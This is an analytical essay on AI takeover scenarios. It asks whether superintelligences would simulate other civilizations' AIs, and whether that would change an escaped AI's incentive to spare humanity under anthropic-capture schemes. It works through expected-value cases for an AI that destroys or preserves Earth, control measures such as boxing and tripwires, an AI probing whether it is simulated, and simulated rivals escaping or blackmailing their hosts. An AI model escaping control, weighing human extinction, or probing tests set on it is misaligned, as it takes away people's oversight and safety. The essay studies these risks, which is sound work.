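# Misaligned superintelligences that simulate AI takeovers to study rival civilizations, and what this means for human survival

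## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Some writers on AI risk have suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might run detailed simulations of other civilizations at the point where they build advanced AI. It would do this to learn what kinds of superintelligence it will one day meet, fight or trade with. If such simulations are common, an AI that has just taken over its world has reason to suspect that it is in one. This matters for human survival because the AI will be deciding at about the same time what to do with the people it has overpowered.

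The question concerns an AI that has escaped human control and can no longer be stopped. It can take the Earth apart for materials, or leave the planet alone and build its industry elsewhere, which would set its goals back slightly. It is indifferent to humans, but it suspects that its world is a simulation run by another AI, also indifferent to humans, that wants to find out what a newly powerful AI will do. Does that suspicion give it a preservation incentive, meaning a reason, based on its own goals, to leave humans alive? Or does the suspicion weaken a reason the AI would otherwise have had?

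### Misaligned AI, simulations and trade without contact

A misaligned AI is one whose goals are not those its makers wanted. A common example is the paperclip maximizer, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, retells a version in which someone gives an AI the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, and the AI can improve itself to do so. The AI has no hostility toward people, but they and their planet are made of matter it can use. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to consume the Earth for some end of its own and wipe out humanity in the process. Any incentive for an AI to preserve humans would have to overcome this default outcome.

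Base reality is the physical world that is not itself a simulation. There may be several levels above it, since people in a simulation could build computers and run simulations of their own. A young AI, one that has just become able to take over its world, cannot yet tell which level it is on. Whether it cares is important and depends on its goal. An AI that wants to finish a calculation can succeed at any level, because the result is the same in a simulation. A paperclip maximizer may well decide that simulated paperclips don't count.

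Why would an AI take the possibility seriously? The usual starting point is an argument about humans. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at the human level survive to technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

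The argument depends on the fraction of people who are simulated. Let F be the share of civilizations that reach maturity, I the share of those that take an interest in simulating their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the simulated fraction is FIN / (FIN + 1). Bostrom estimated that simulating all of humankind's mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so N could be enormous. If one civilization in a thousand matures, one in a thousand of those takes an interest, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, then FIN is 1,000 and the simulated fraction is 99.9%. With N that large, the fraction is low only if F or I is very close to zero.

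Moving from that share to a belief about oneself requires another premise, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If someone knows that a fraction x of people like them live in simulations, and has no evidence about whether they do, they should assign probability x to living in one. Anthropic reasoning works in the other direction, inferring how common a situation is from the fact that one is in it. Arguments about simulated AIs use both kinds of reasoning.

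In the 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over the three propositions rather than concluding that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. He also notes that he limited the original paper to ancestor simulations because the method is more secure there, and that it is less clear whether the indifference principle extends to observers who differ greatly from one another. This caution applies here because a misaligned superintelligence curious about foreign civilizations would not be simulating its ancestors, and the mind wondering whether it is simulated would be an AI.

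The last basic idea is acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. LessWrong's *acausal trade* entry traces it to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Players who can predict each other can each cooperate on condition that the other does. Backing out at the last moment gains nothing, because a good predictor would foresee that too. In the entry's toy example, one agent wants time and another wants space, and neither knows beforehand which sort of world it will land in. Both do better on average if each works toward the other's goal whenever it lands in a world better suited to that goal. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before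 learning which situation it is in, keeps its side of the bargain even after discovering that it is the one that must work for the other.

The conditions are demanding because each party needs some reason to think the other exists, enough insight to predict it, and something to offer that the other wants.

### The hope: an AI that may be on trial

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, that humans could protect themselves by exploiting an AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Nelson imagined a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. To deter such an AI, Nelson would make a public promise long beforehand. If humanity ends up with a friendly AI instead, Nelson will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have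 been built, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and will run the copy until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. If the copy goes ahead, Nelson will shut it down before the calculation finishes. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, it may complete the calculation by some harmless route. A real rogue AI that had read the whole internet would know about the promise but could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it might hold back.

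Nelson thought the idea had a small but not negligible chance of success, and was worth trying given the stakes. On the blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson listed six things that could make an AI immune to it. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations, its programmers might have built in an axiom that its world is real, or it might have a goal that refers explicitly to things outside any simulation. The page also mentions a precursor, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a human takes the AI's place. The human, Dr. Evil, learns that he may be a duplicate who faces torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion.

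Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the mechanism anthropic capture. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a method of capability control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists it alongside boxing (cutting the AI off from the outside world) and tripwires (shutting the AI down if it crosses a boundary). An early form of the idea appears in the 2003 paper, where Bostrom remarked that if nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish what they do.

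Anthropic capture doesn't require a promise, because the AI's own uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation is enough. But Nelson's promise also specified which behaviour would earn the reward, and without it the AI has to guess. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tries to tell the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, whose makers are testing its benevolence to humans, and it cites Nelson's idea as support.

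The fullest version so far is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). It begins with a humanity that has built a superintelligence that shares its goals and has spread over a large part of the universe. This humanity spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool a young AI that has not yet had time to build much smarter successors. If computers cannot manage that, Matolcsi would set aside physical planets where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots keep watch.

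When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the operators watch what it does. They want it to stabilize the world and prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leave humans unharmed. Then they want it to modify its own code so that it and its successors will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it makes a serious attempt to find out first.

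An AI that complies gets 10 planets in the operators' universe, which it can use for anything except torturing sentient beings, while one that refuses can expect, at most, a server to run on. Killing people during the takeover reduces the reward proportionally, but an AI that keeps only some humans alive and free still gets 2 planets.

A young AI in base reality, where humanity failed, cannot rule out that it is in one of the simulations. By sparing humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is a test. If these are the only two possibilities and the test has probability p, sparing humans is the better choice when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Matolcsi treats the 10 as a placeholder. If the successful humans judge that their success was unlikely, they can run more simulations or offer more planets.

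The order of events matters. The AI binds itself first and is then free to conquer the rest of the universe. The further it gets, the less plausible it becomes that anyone would simulate so much territory. Eventually it may feel sure that its world was real all along, but by then the commitment is part of its code.

Matolcsi thinks humans could ask for more from an AI with a limited goal, such as its own survival. Such an AI gains little from one more planet but loses everything if someone switches it off. The operators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. They would let it live with probability 50% if it only spared the humans, and with probability at most 25% if it did neither.

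Matolcsi accepts that the scheme amounts to acausal trade between the worlds where humanity succeeds and the worlds where it fails, and that the successful worlds give up planets they could have filled with good lives. Someone who cares only about total value should reject the deal. Matolcsi would take it anyway because of not wanting friends and their children to die. Matolcsi published the proposal partly so that a future AI would find it and count it as evidence that such simulations exist. Soares had already objected to similar plans.

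### An observer who pays nothing

The scheme works only if whoever runs the simulations wants humans to live. Matolcsi acknowledges that misaligned AIs might also simulate the Earth, but guesses that a civilization aligned with humans has at least as good a reason to, and probably a better one. Miller and Turchin (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Our Reality*. They think our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer that wants to map the rivals it may encounter.

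Such a simulator would be running an observation simulation, in which the operator only wants to learn what happens and neither rewards nor punishes the AI inside. Nelson and Matolcsi instead describe incentive simulations, in which the operator rewards or punishes the AI for how it behaves, for example by giving it 10 planets. A young AI cannot tell the two apart from the inside, because it sees the same Earth and faces the same choice in both.

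Suppose a young AI is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, but thinks that only one simulation in a thousand rewards it for sparing humans. Suppose also that planets in the other simulations are worth nothing to it. If it spares humans, it can expect to gain 0.99 × 0.001 × 10 planets, or 0.0099, and to lose 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. The expected loss is slightly larger, so the AI uses up the Earth even though it is nearly certain that this Earth is not real. If every simulation offered the reward, the expected gain would be 9.9 planets against the same loss.

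On these assumptions, the AI has to weigh simulations that reward good behavior against base reality, and its overall confidence that it is in a simulation does not affect the decision. An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation therefore won't necessarily behave well. Observers weaken Matolcsi's argument to the extent that they take probability away from the simulations that offer rewards. If observers add simulations without reducing the number that offer rewards, the balance between those and base reality stays the same.

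The kind of simulation is also separate from the character of whoever runs it, though the two are easy to confuse. A successful humanity could simulate takeovers out of historical curiosity without rewarding anyone, while a misaligned superintelligence could run incentive simulations and reward whatever suits its plans, which might or might not include sparing humans.

### The questions in order

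The possibility of a misaligned observer could therefore weaken the preservation incentive, leave it unchanged, or strengthen it if the observer has some use for AIs that spare their makers. Which of these is right depends on six questions, and the later ones arise in full only if the earlier answers favour the observer.

1. Would a superintelligence gain enough from knowing its rivals in advance to spend serious resources on finding out? If not, the observer disappears and Matolcsi's scheme faces only its other difficulties.
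2. Would it learn this by simulating whole civilizations? A cheaper method, such as general theory or a crude model with no complete minds in it, would leave nobody inside to wonder.
3. How probable should a young AI think it that it is in an observation simulation, as against a paying one or base reality?
4. Does the observer care what the AI does to humans, or only about other things, such as its final goals, its military strength and whether it keeps its bargains?
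5. Given all that, does the AI get more of what it wants by sparing humans? An updateless agent may answer differently from one that considers only the world in front of it.
6. What should the AI do if several simulators want different things from it, and one of them offers more for destroying the Earth than Matolcsi offers for sparing it?

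## What a superintelligence would gain from knowing its rivals

An AI benefits from knowing about other superintelligences only if the knowledge changes what it does. A paperclip maximizer doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, so it will study other civilizations only if it expects this to lead to more paperclips. Writers have proposed that it might want to talk to other superintelligences, defend itself against them, bargain with them before contact, or trade with those it can never reach. These uses require different kinds of information, and some require very little.

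### Someone to talk to

In his talk *Why Now?*, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn (2012) supposed that superintelligences want to find one another and communicate. They think so fast that light seems slow to them, travel wastes energy, and no signal will ever reach the distant parts of a multiverse. But Tallinn assumed that every physical process, including a superintelligence, is a computation that another computer could repeat. One superintelligence could therefore build a working copy of another and talk to that. If the other had also built an accurate copy of the first, the result could be indistinguishable from a conversation between the originals. A superintelligence doesn't know in advance whom to copy, so it searches through many physically possible superintelligences and keeps those that seem most interesting and useful as partners.

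Tallinn mentions good arguments that superintelligences would want to communicate, but doesn't give them in the talk. An AI that doesn't value company for its own sake would need a practical reason to seek a partner. If it only wanted new ideas, it could design a brilliant mind on its own computers, without finding out how common such minds are or watching the civilizations that build them. It would need a partner that exists elsewhere only if it wanted something a simulated one couldn't provide, such as peace with a rival or some action in a place the AI can't reach.

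### Rivals it will meet

By 2011, people had proposed a defensive version of the motive, in which superintelligences simulate how others originate to avoid being overrun by expansionist aliens. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin develop this idea with a paperclip maximizer that wants to know what share of its resources to put into military capacity. The answer depends on what sorts of superintelligence it will encounter. Those that started early matter most because they have had the longest time to expand and will hold the most territory.

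The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues estimate how likely such a meeting is with their "grabby aliens" model. A grabby civilization expands, holds its territory for a very long time, and prevents new civilizations from arising inside it. The model starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. Advanced life probably has to get through several very unlikely steps, so it becomes more likely the longer a planet has had, and many stars will burn for far longer than the universe has existed. We would therefore expect most civilizations to appear long after ours. Hanson's explanation for our early date is that new civilizations can't appear once grabby ones have taken all the space.

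The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the history of life on Earth, sets how steeply the rate of new civilizations rises with time. The date when humanity appeared gives a rough idea of how common grabby civilizations are. Their speed is inferred from the fact that we see none, since slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived. With these values, grabby civilizations have already filled about half of the universe, and a civilization that set out from Earth would meet one in roughly a billion years. In *Alien Civilizations, UFOs, and the Future of Humanity*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson describes a few billion years of expansion, followed by meetings and then roughly 100 billion years in which neighbours remain in contact. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL*, an essay on cooperation between distant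 civilizations, estimates that aliens would take about two thirds of the space that humans could reach before them if humans never came.

If this model is roughly right, a superintelligence should expect neighbours, but that is a large conclusion to draw from very little data. For instance, if planets around small, long-lived stars are bad places for life, humanity is not especially early and there may be no deadline to explain. Miller and Turchin list another way their thesis could fail: intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe may expand so fast, that a paperclip maximizer calculates it will almost certainly never meet anyone.

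An AI could wait until it sees a rival and still have time to build weapons. Suppose the rival starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the first light from it arrives after a billion years and its frontier about 110 million years later. But an AI that has already turned everything into paperclips has nothing left to build weapons from, so it has to decide much earlier how much to hold back. The AI might also see that something is expanding without being able to tell what it wants.

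Knowing its rivals can also help a superintelligence avoid war. *Our Reality* suggests that superintelligences able to infer each other's values could reduce destructive conflict, and start to trade, even before they meet. It doesn't explain how, but the logic is familiar from human wars. Say two AIs dispute 200 units of resources, and a war would destroy 50 of them. If each expects a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth 75 units to each and an even split is worth 100, so they split. If each wrongly expects a 70% chance, fighting seems worth 105 and neither accepts the even split. Accurate models of each other's strength would correct these estimates. Knowing each other's goals also helps, because an AI that wants only starlight can leave the planets to one that wants metal.

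### What the information is worth

A small example shows how much an AI should spend to learn about a rival. The AI expects to meet one other superintelligence and puts the chance that it is hostile at 30%. A hostile rival would take 200 units of the AI's resources if unopposed. A defence that stops it completely takes 80 units to build, and the AI has to build it before finding out whether the rival is hostile. Without the defence, the AI loses 60 units on average (0.3 × 200), which is less than the 80 it would spend on the defence, so it builds nothing. If it knew for sure whether the rival was hostile, it would build the defence only when needed and spend 24 units on average (0.3 × 80). Knowing would therefore save it 36 units on average, which is the most that any information about the rival's hostility can be worth.

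Simulating many possible civilizations is worth less, because it might show what share of the superintelligences built by evolved species turn out hostile, but not which kind is on its way. In the example, the defence is worth building once the chance of hostility passes 40%, where the expected loss without it reaches 80. If a million simulations confirm the original 30%, the AI gains nothing from them, because it still won't build the defence.

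Learning how common hostile superintelligences are is useful when the AI is unsure of the frequency. Suppose its 30% estimate is an average over two theories. With probability two-thirds, 10% of superintelligences are hostile, and with probability one-third, 70% are. Simulations could show which theory is right. If the first is right, the AI builds no defence and loses 20 units on average. If the second is right, it gives up 80 units to build one. Its expected loss falls from 60 units to 40, so the simulations are worth 20 units.

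Simulations can also teach the AI which visible features predict hostility. Suppose half of all rivals have a feature visible from far away, and simulations show that 50% of the rivals with it are hostile, compared with 10% of the rest. The AI then defends itself only against rivals with the feature. This lowers its average loss from 60 to 50, so the knowledge is worth 10.

The AI could learn more from a simulation that started from observations of one particular civilization. In the LessWrong discussion *Dreams of AIXI*, one commenter interprets a category of alien simulations as, roughly, aliens finding an early humanity and trying to predict what it will do.

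For an AI with many rivals, knowing how often rivals are hostile can be as useful as knowing which ones are. Suppose it expects a thousand rivals and defends itself with a fleet, which it must build in advance but can send wherever trouble appears. The fleet costs 80 units for each hostile rival it is able to stop. The AI then needs to know only how many rivals are hostile, which is about 100 under one theory and 700 under the other. If it can't tell which theory is right, its best plan is to build a fleet big enough for 100, and it expects to lose 48 units per rival. If it knows the frequency, it builds a fleet of the right size and expects to lose 24, the same as with perfect information. The example is close to Miller and Turchin's scenario, since their simulator wants to set an overall military budget. But a fleet that takes millions of years to cross the AI's territory is less flexible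 than the example assumes, so the real value of knowing the frequency probably lies somewhere in between.

None of this requires a huge number of simulations. After 1,000 independent runs, an estimate near 30% will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the truth. More runs mainly help with finer distinctions or rare types, such as a one-in-a-million AI that is unusually dangerous. A superintelligence that only wanted to choose between the two theories above could stop early.

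The computing power needed for each simulation is probably not the obstacle. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a planet-sized computer could run humankind's entire mental history about a million times a second. A reply in the discussion under *Our Reality* likewise assumes that the simulations would take few resources compared with the value of learning about potential enemies and trading partners. But the same computer could be planning a war or designing a fleet, so the simulations have to be more useful than those alternatives as well as worth the resources they take.

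### When there is little to learn

All of these calculations assume that rivals differ in ways that matter, but they may not. Miller and Turchin concede that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another, in which case simulating their origins would be pointless. Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that their goals might also be similar. Although an unaligned AI could have any of an unlimited number of goals, almost all the alignment failures that actually happen, across all civilizations, might produce AIs that are misaligned in the same direction.

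If superintelligences converge on the same kind of goal, whether they have reason to fight depends on the goal. Two AIs that both want as many paperclips as possible, and don't care who makes them, have no reason to fight, but two that each want to survive and control their own territory have plenty. In either case, a superintelligence that knew of the convergence could plan its defences without surveying its rivals. A modest number of simulations might be enough to discover the convergence.

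Some policies also require little knowledge of rival civilizations. For example, the economist Wim Naudé recommends that humans speed up AI development as a precaution, based on the dark forest hypothesis that civilizations hide or strike first because none can trust the others. Cooperative policies can be just as general. Superintelligences might all agree that whichever turns out to be stronger will leave the weaker one some territory, which almost any AI could use, whatever its goals. Detailed knowledge of another civilization's values matters more when an AI wants to act on that civilization's behalf.

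### Partners it will never meet

Values matter most in acausal trade. *Implications of ECL* concerns one form of it, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Finnveden credits to a 2017 paper by Caspar Oesterheld. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains many agents who reason much as I do but want different things. If I decide to use some of my resources for their goals, my decision is evidence that they will use some of theirs for mine. If that evidence is strong enough, and each of us loses less by helping than the others gain, I should expect to gain overall.

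A trader in this position can't ask its partners what they want. Finnveden argues that future actors will be better placed than people today to cooperate in this way, partly because they will know much more about what other value systems exist. Suppose 60% of an AI's potential partners want more computation and 5% want planets with living civilizations left alone. Providing computation would please twelve times as many partners, but the AI should still choose to leave a planet alone if that means giving up few enough resources, and it might mean giving up very few. To make that choice, the AI needs at least a rough idea of the percentages. It also needs to know how much the different partners control and whether they would reciprocate.

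Simulating many civilizations can indicate how common different values are among them, which is more useful for acausal trade than for defence against one rival. An acausal trader deals with a whole population and does not need to identify any single member, whereas an AI that fears a particular neighbour needs information about that neighbour. Acausal trade could also motivate a superintelligence that is alone in its part of the universe, since it could still care about the distribution of values elsewhere even if physical contact were impossible.

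The conditions are stricter, though. The AI must care about what happens in places it can never affect. A paperclip maximizer meets this condition if it values every paperclip in existence, but not if it values only those it makes. The AI must also treat its own decisions as evidence about the decisions of very different minds, or as somehow linked to them. Finnveden is quite uncertain, but guesses that one person's choice is at least 10% as much evidence about the choices of people with different values as about the choices of people with the same values. The figure could be much lower for two AIs built by different species.

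Watching other AIs creates a further difficulty. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do can influence only what it hasn't yet learned. If it has already watched a perfect copy of a distant trader refuse to cooperate, its own generosity no longer tells it anything about what that trader will do. According to *Implications of ECL*, learning can harm an agent under every formal decision theory so far. A careful trader would want to find out what others value without learning what they decide, or it would settle its policy before looking. To avoid learning their decisions, it might stop a simulation early or have it report only some of the results.

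Bostrom is more hopeful that distant powers can coordinate. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever entities dominate at the largest scale, and suggests that they might predict one another's choices and base their own on those predictions. This could produce norms even among powers with different goals. A newcomer would then have a strong reason to learn the norms, but perhaps less reason to learn what each member of the host wants.

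### Watching others do philosophy

In the discussion under *Our Reality*, Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory, suggested that our simulators may have a motive unrelated to rivalry. They may be trying to solve philosophy and want to see how other civilizations approach it. Those civilizations might have ideas that the simulators lack, or reveal blind spots in the simulators' methods. The simulators could even answer some questions by counting, such as whether every advanced civilization arrives at the same values or the same theory of rational decision.

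Other participants weren't convinced, and asked why simulators who know more philosophy than we do wouldn't teach us first and see what we add. Dai replied that they might distrust their own approach. It could be wrong but so attractive that anyone who learned it would stop looking for alternatives, or it could keep them from finding the correct answer. Dai pointed to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, whose followers struggle to appreciate each other's work, and suggested it may help to let separate traditions develop fully before they interact.

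Dai finds this more plausible than mapping rivals because humans seem unlikely to invent a superintelligence that the simulators haven't already seen or thought of. That objection applies to simulators looking for new types of superintelligence, but it is weaker if they want to know how common each type is, since another example of a familiar type still adds to the count.

The two motives would lead to different simulations. A simulator interested in rivals has reason to focus on the years when a civilization builds its AI, while one interested in philosophy has no special reason to care about a takeover, except that it may end the civilization's thinking. But the motives can overlap. A misaligned AI that hopes to trade acausally would also want to know whether advanced minds agree on decision theory, because the trade depends on that agreement.

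### Whether the observers would be misaligned

Miller and Turchin call their simulator a paperclip maximizer because they expect most superintelligences to be something like one. They think humans are likely to build a misaligned AI and are a fairly typical technological species, so misaligned AIs must be common. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had posted a very similar idea, objected in the discussion to their insisting on a paperclip maximizer. He argued that a new superintelligence would want to know whom it will meet whatever its goals are, and that some aligned superintelligences will be expansionist too.

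Miles is right that the motive to study rivals doesn't favour misaligned superintelligences over aligned ones. An aligned superintelligence has people to protect and resources to lose, so a hostile neighbour is at least as bad for it as for a misaligned one. If both kinds devote the same fraction of their resources to simulations, the misaligned AIs' share of the simulations will match their share of the resources. Their share of the simulations will be larger only if they are more willing than aligned AIs to use resources this way.

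Moral scruples might leave most simulations of worlds like ours to misaligned superintelligences. Our world contains a great deal of suffering, which *Our Reality* treats as evidence about who would create it. Many people's morality would forbid such a simulation, while a paperclip maximizer would be indifferent. Suppose aligned and misaligned superintelligences each hold half of the resources, but only one aligned superintelligence in ten is willing to simulate worlds like ours. Misaligned ones would then run 10 out of every 11 such simulations, or about 91%. If they held 80% of the resources instead, they would run about 98%.

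Scruples might not prevent these simulations. One participant in the discussion argued that even an aligned AI might run them, because it could fake most of the suffering and give full minds mainly to the people directly involved in building AI. Another pointed out that some moral theories count existence as good despite moments of suffering, and that simulators could compensate people afterwards. An aligned superintelligence might also judge that a better defence against a hostile neighbour is worth some harm to the people simulated.

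Safety is another reason for the makers of an aligned AI to keep it from studying aliens, at least at first. *Distant SIs*, an entry from the AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, recommends building early AIs so that they don't think about alien civilizations. An AI that modelled a hostile superintelligence in enough detail might let it escape or give in to its blackmail. It might also commit "mindcrime", meaning harm to conscious minds inside its own computations. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, says the risk of escape doesn't concern him. Yudkowsky argues that it should be taken seriously when an AI with deliberately limited aims contains a smaller but unlimited and hostile one. The entry makes an exception for an AI whose values and robustness its makers trust completely, so the restriction would probably delay the study of aliens rather than prevent it. A misaligned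 AI would also have reason to fear escape and blackmail, since a rival that got out could take its resources, but it wouldn't care about mindcrime.

Alignment is also an imperfect stand-in for concern about humans, because an AI aligned with aliens may not care about us. An alien civilization could solve alignment completely, care deeply about its own kind, and still simulate human history with as few scruples as a paperclip maximizer. The share of observers indifferent to humans could therefore be high even if most superintelligences are aligned.

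## Whether simulation is the best way to learn about rivals

A superintelligence with good reasons to study its rivals could do so without simulating them, by reasoning from general principles, fitting a statistical model, or listening for civilizations that really exist. The choice of method matters to a young AI because it can only be inside the superintelligence's research if that research involves running a young AI.

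### What theory leaves open

*Our Reality* starts its case for simulation from the claim that evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than there are possible kinds of superintelligence. An observer that can't survey every possible superintelligence might still survey the species that could build one, and see which ones they build.

If all superintelligences ended up behaving alike, an observer could learn how rivals behave from theory alone, without running simulations. Otherwise, theory helps more with some questions than with others. For example, an observer might use game theory to work out how a paperclip maximizer should treat a neighbour that wants only starlight, but not how many paperclip maximizers there are.

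One commenter under the post thought that an AI preparing for war would do better to build weapons and study very advanced game theory than to simulate its rivals. On this view, a superintelligence will keep changing long after any feasible simulation of it has ended, so studying its origins would be like studying bacteria to understand the psychology of the humans they will evolve into. The comparison is fair for abilities and tactics but probably wrong about goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips expects fewer of them if its successors have a different goal, so it has a reason to pass its goal on unchanged. Bacteria had no such reason and couldn't have acted on one. If new AIs lock in their goals early, an observer could learn those goals from a simulation and use theory to work out the tactics.

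The observer can also learn from its own history. Suppose it reruns its training 1,000 times from different random starting points, and 950 of the resulting AIs want roughly what it wants. Accidents of training then matter little, and it can concentrate on how species differ. If only 50 do, it could know everything about a species and still be unsure what that species' AI would want. This experiment needs no simulated society, because the training data already exist. For an alien species, the observer would have to generate the data. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) lists data generation as a possible purpose of simulations in its own right, since an AI still based on neural networks might simulate a large world to get training material for its next version. A few such worlds could supply a great deal of data, though.

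### Models with nobody inside

Another commenter under *Our Reality* argued that simulating the whole Earth would be wasteful if the aim is only to find out what kind of AI humans would build. The commenter compared this to simulating a car, which engineers do without tracking its molecules. The same resources could run many orders of magnitude more histories if each were simplified, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. Miller and Turchin themselves list direct estimation, without any simulations, among the ways their thesis could be false.

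Running a crude model more times doesn't correct its bias. If a model overstates the share of hostile AIs by 10 percentage points, a million runs will leave it 10 points off, while 1,000 faithful, detailed runs will usually get within 3. The observer could run some histories both ways, measure how the crude results differ from the detailed ones, and use the difference to correct the remaining crude results. With unlimited crude runs, it would need only 1 − r² times as many detailed runs as before, where r is the correlation between the two kinds of result. At a correlation of 0.9, 190 detailed runs would give the same precision as 1,000 did before, and at 0.99 about 20 would. The observer therefore needs fewer detailed simulations as its models improve, but it will want some for as long as the models need checking.

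Miller and Turchin think many of the people in a detailed run would not be conscious. This makes no difference to a young AI, which sees the same behaviour either way. It matters more whether the observer computes the AI's own reasoning in full. If so, the AI would be as uncertain in a world where no one else is conscious as in a world of eight billion conscious people.

One participant in the discussion argued that a simulation can matter to an AI's decision even if nobody is inside it. If a simplified model correctly predicts what an AI will decide, the AI's decision determines the prediction, much as the sum of two numbers determines what any working calculator will display. An AI that accepts this and cares what the observer does with the prediction has to take even crude models into account, while an AI that considers only whether it might be inside a simulation can ignore them.

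### Listening for real civilizations

A signal comes from a rival that exists or once existed, whereas simulations show what kinds of rival could exist. In November 2025, Miller and Turchin's *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposed that humans broadcast a warning that Earth may soon produce a misaligned superintelligence. The message would advise aliens not to run or build anything based on transmissions from Earth until they have verified that no malicious AI controls it. A superintelligence that picked up the message would learn about a possible rival with almost no effort. But humans would have sent it before the AI existed, so it would describe their fears rather than the AI's actual goals.

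Listening has other drawbacks. Miller and Turchin argue that a misaligned AI could spread fastest by transmitting a program that takes over any civilization that runs it. If so, signals from the most dangerous rivals would be the least safe to study. Signals would also be out of date. A listener in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would learn about Earth as it was 2.5 million years earlier.

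A listener can learn little from silence. Miller and Turchin describe a "reverse dark forest" in which civilizations keep quiet to make misaligned AIs unsure who else is out there. An AI on Earth that sent a message to Andromeda would have to wait 5 million years before the lack of a reply meant anything. Even civilizations willing to talk may do so only briefly. One commenter pointed out that humanity has perhaps a couple of centuries between learning to use radio and either destroying itself or becoming wiser. Another asked how large a transmitter and receiver a message to Andromeda would need. Someone replied that advanced civilizations probably have bigger receivers, but nobody in the discussion calculated the sizes needed.

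Even without signals, an observer could choose real planets to simulate. Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, as Miller and Turchin note, so a distant superintelligence could know which planets have life long before any signals come from them.

### One past, many endings

If the observer does want detailed runs, starting each one from scratch would waste computation. Tallinn described a more efficient method, which programmers call tree search. The observer runs one history until it produces a superintelligence, backs up one step, changes something and runs the last step again. Then it backs up two steps and does the same, and so on. When several histories share a past, the observer computes that past only once.

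A history with ten points at which events can go either of two ways has 1,024 possible endings. Each complete history has 11 segments, so running them all separately means computing 11,264 segments. The tree has one segment before the first branching, two after it, then four, and so on up to 1,024. That makes 2,047 segments, less than a fifth as many. The observer also needs to store only the ten branching points on its current path. If the opening segment contains billions of years of evolution and takes a thousand times as much computation as each later one, separate runs take about 340 times as much computation as the tree.

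Half of the segments, 1,024 out of 2,047, are in the last stage, and another quarter are in the stage before it. Tallinn noted that simulated moments therefore become exponentially more common as a civilization approaches superintelligence, which affects the probability that an AI at that stage should assign to being simulated.

The 1,024 endings provide less information than 1,024 independent ones would, because they all come from one species on one planet. If the results of any two endings have a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula from survey statistics, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), shows that the 1,024 endings provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. An observer that wants to know the range of superintelligences in the universe has to branch much earlier, at the origin of the species or of life itself, and so loses much of the saving. One participant in the discussion of *Our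 Reality* likewise guessed that most of the variation comes from the kind of species and civilization that builds the AI, and some from unexpected events shortly before the AI appears.

### Spending runs on the open cases

The observer doesn't have to explore every branch equally. A commenter under *Our Reality* suggested that it might concentrate on situations where a small disturbance changes the outcome, and explained the idea with poker. A tester could judge a poker program by having it play 100 million hands, but would learn nothing from many of them. The program folds every time it is dealt a seven and a two in an early position. Even a pair of aces can be uninformative if the program raises and everyone else always folds.

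The tester deals 100,000 starting situations and plays each one 100 times. The tester then picks the 10,000 with the most variable results, such as a king and queen of the same suit facing a re-raise, which sometimes win a lot and sometimes lose a lot, and plays each of these another 1,000 times. Next, the tester looks for the most variable sets of shared cards and repeats the process. The first two rounds take 20 million hands, a fifth of the original number, and half of those go to the situations that were hardest to predict.

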